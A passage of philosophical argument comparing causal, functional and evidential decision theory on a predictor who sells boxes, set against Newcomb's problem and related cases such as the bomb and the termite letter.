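Defenders of CDT usually say of Newcomb's problem that the predictor never offered rational agents a million. That reply is weaker here, because the buyer could have kept its money by walking away. Schwarz writes that most causal decision theorists don't agree that CDT gets cases like Death in Damascus wrong, and that he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. A defender could say that the CDT agent buys the box it thinks is more likely to be full, and that the expected loss comes from treating the purchase as evidence about the contents.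 But the agent itself relies on that evidence on Monday, when it pays a fee to avoid Tuesday's offer.

An FDT agent refuses the seller's offer if its graph has an arrow from its function to her prediction, because whichever box it imagines buying is then probably empty. If she instead relies on a mere correlation, such as one with the buyer's nationality, it buys a box, as a CDT agent does. It would then lose the same $0.25 on average if she could still predict its choice with 75% accuracy. An EDT agent refuses in both cases, because it needs to know only how often her predictions are right. It also takes the right-hand box when it sees the bomb, but it would still pay the sender of the termite letter.
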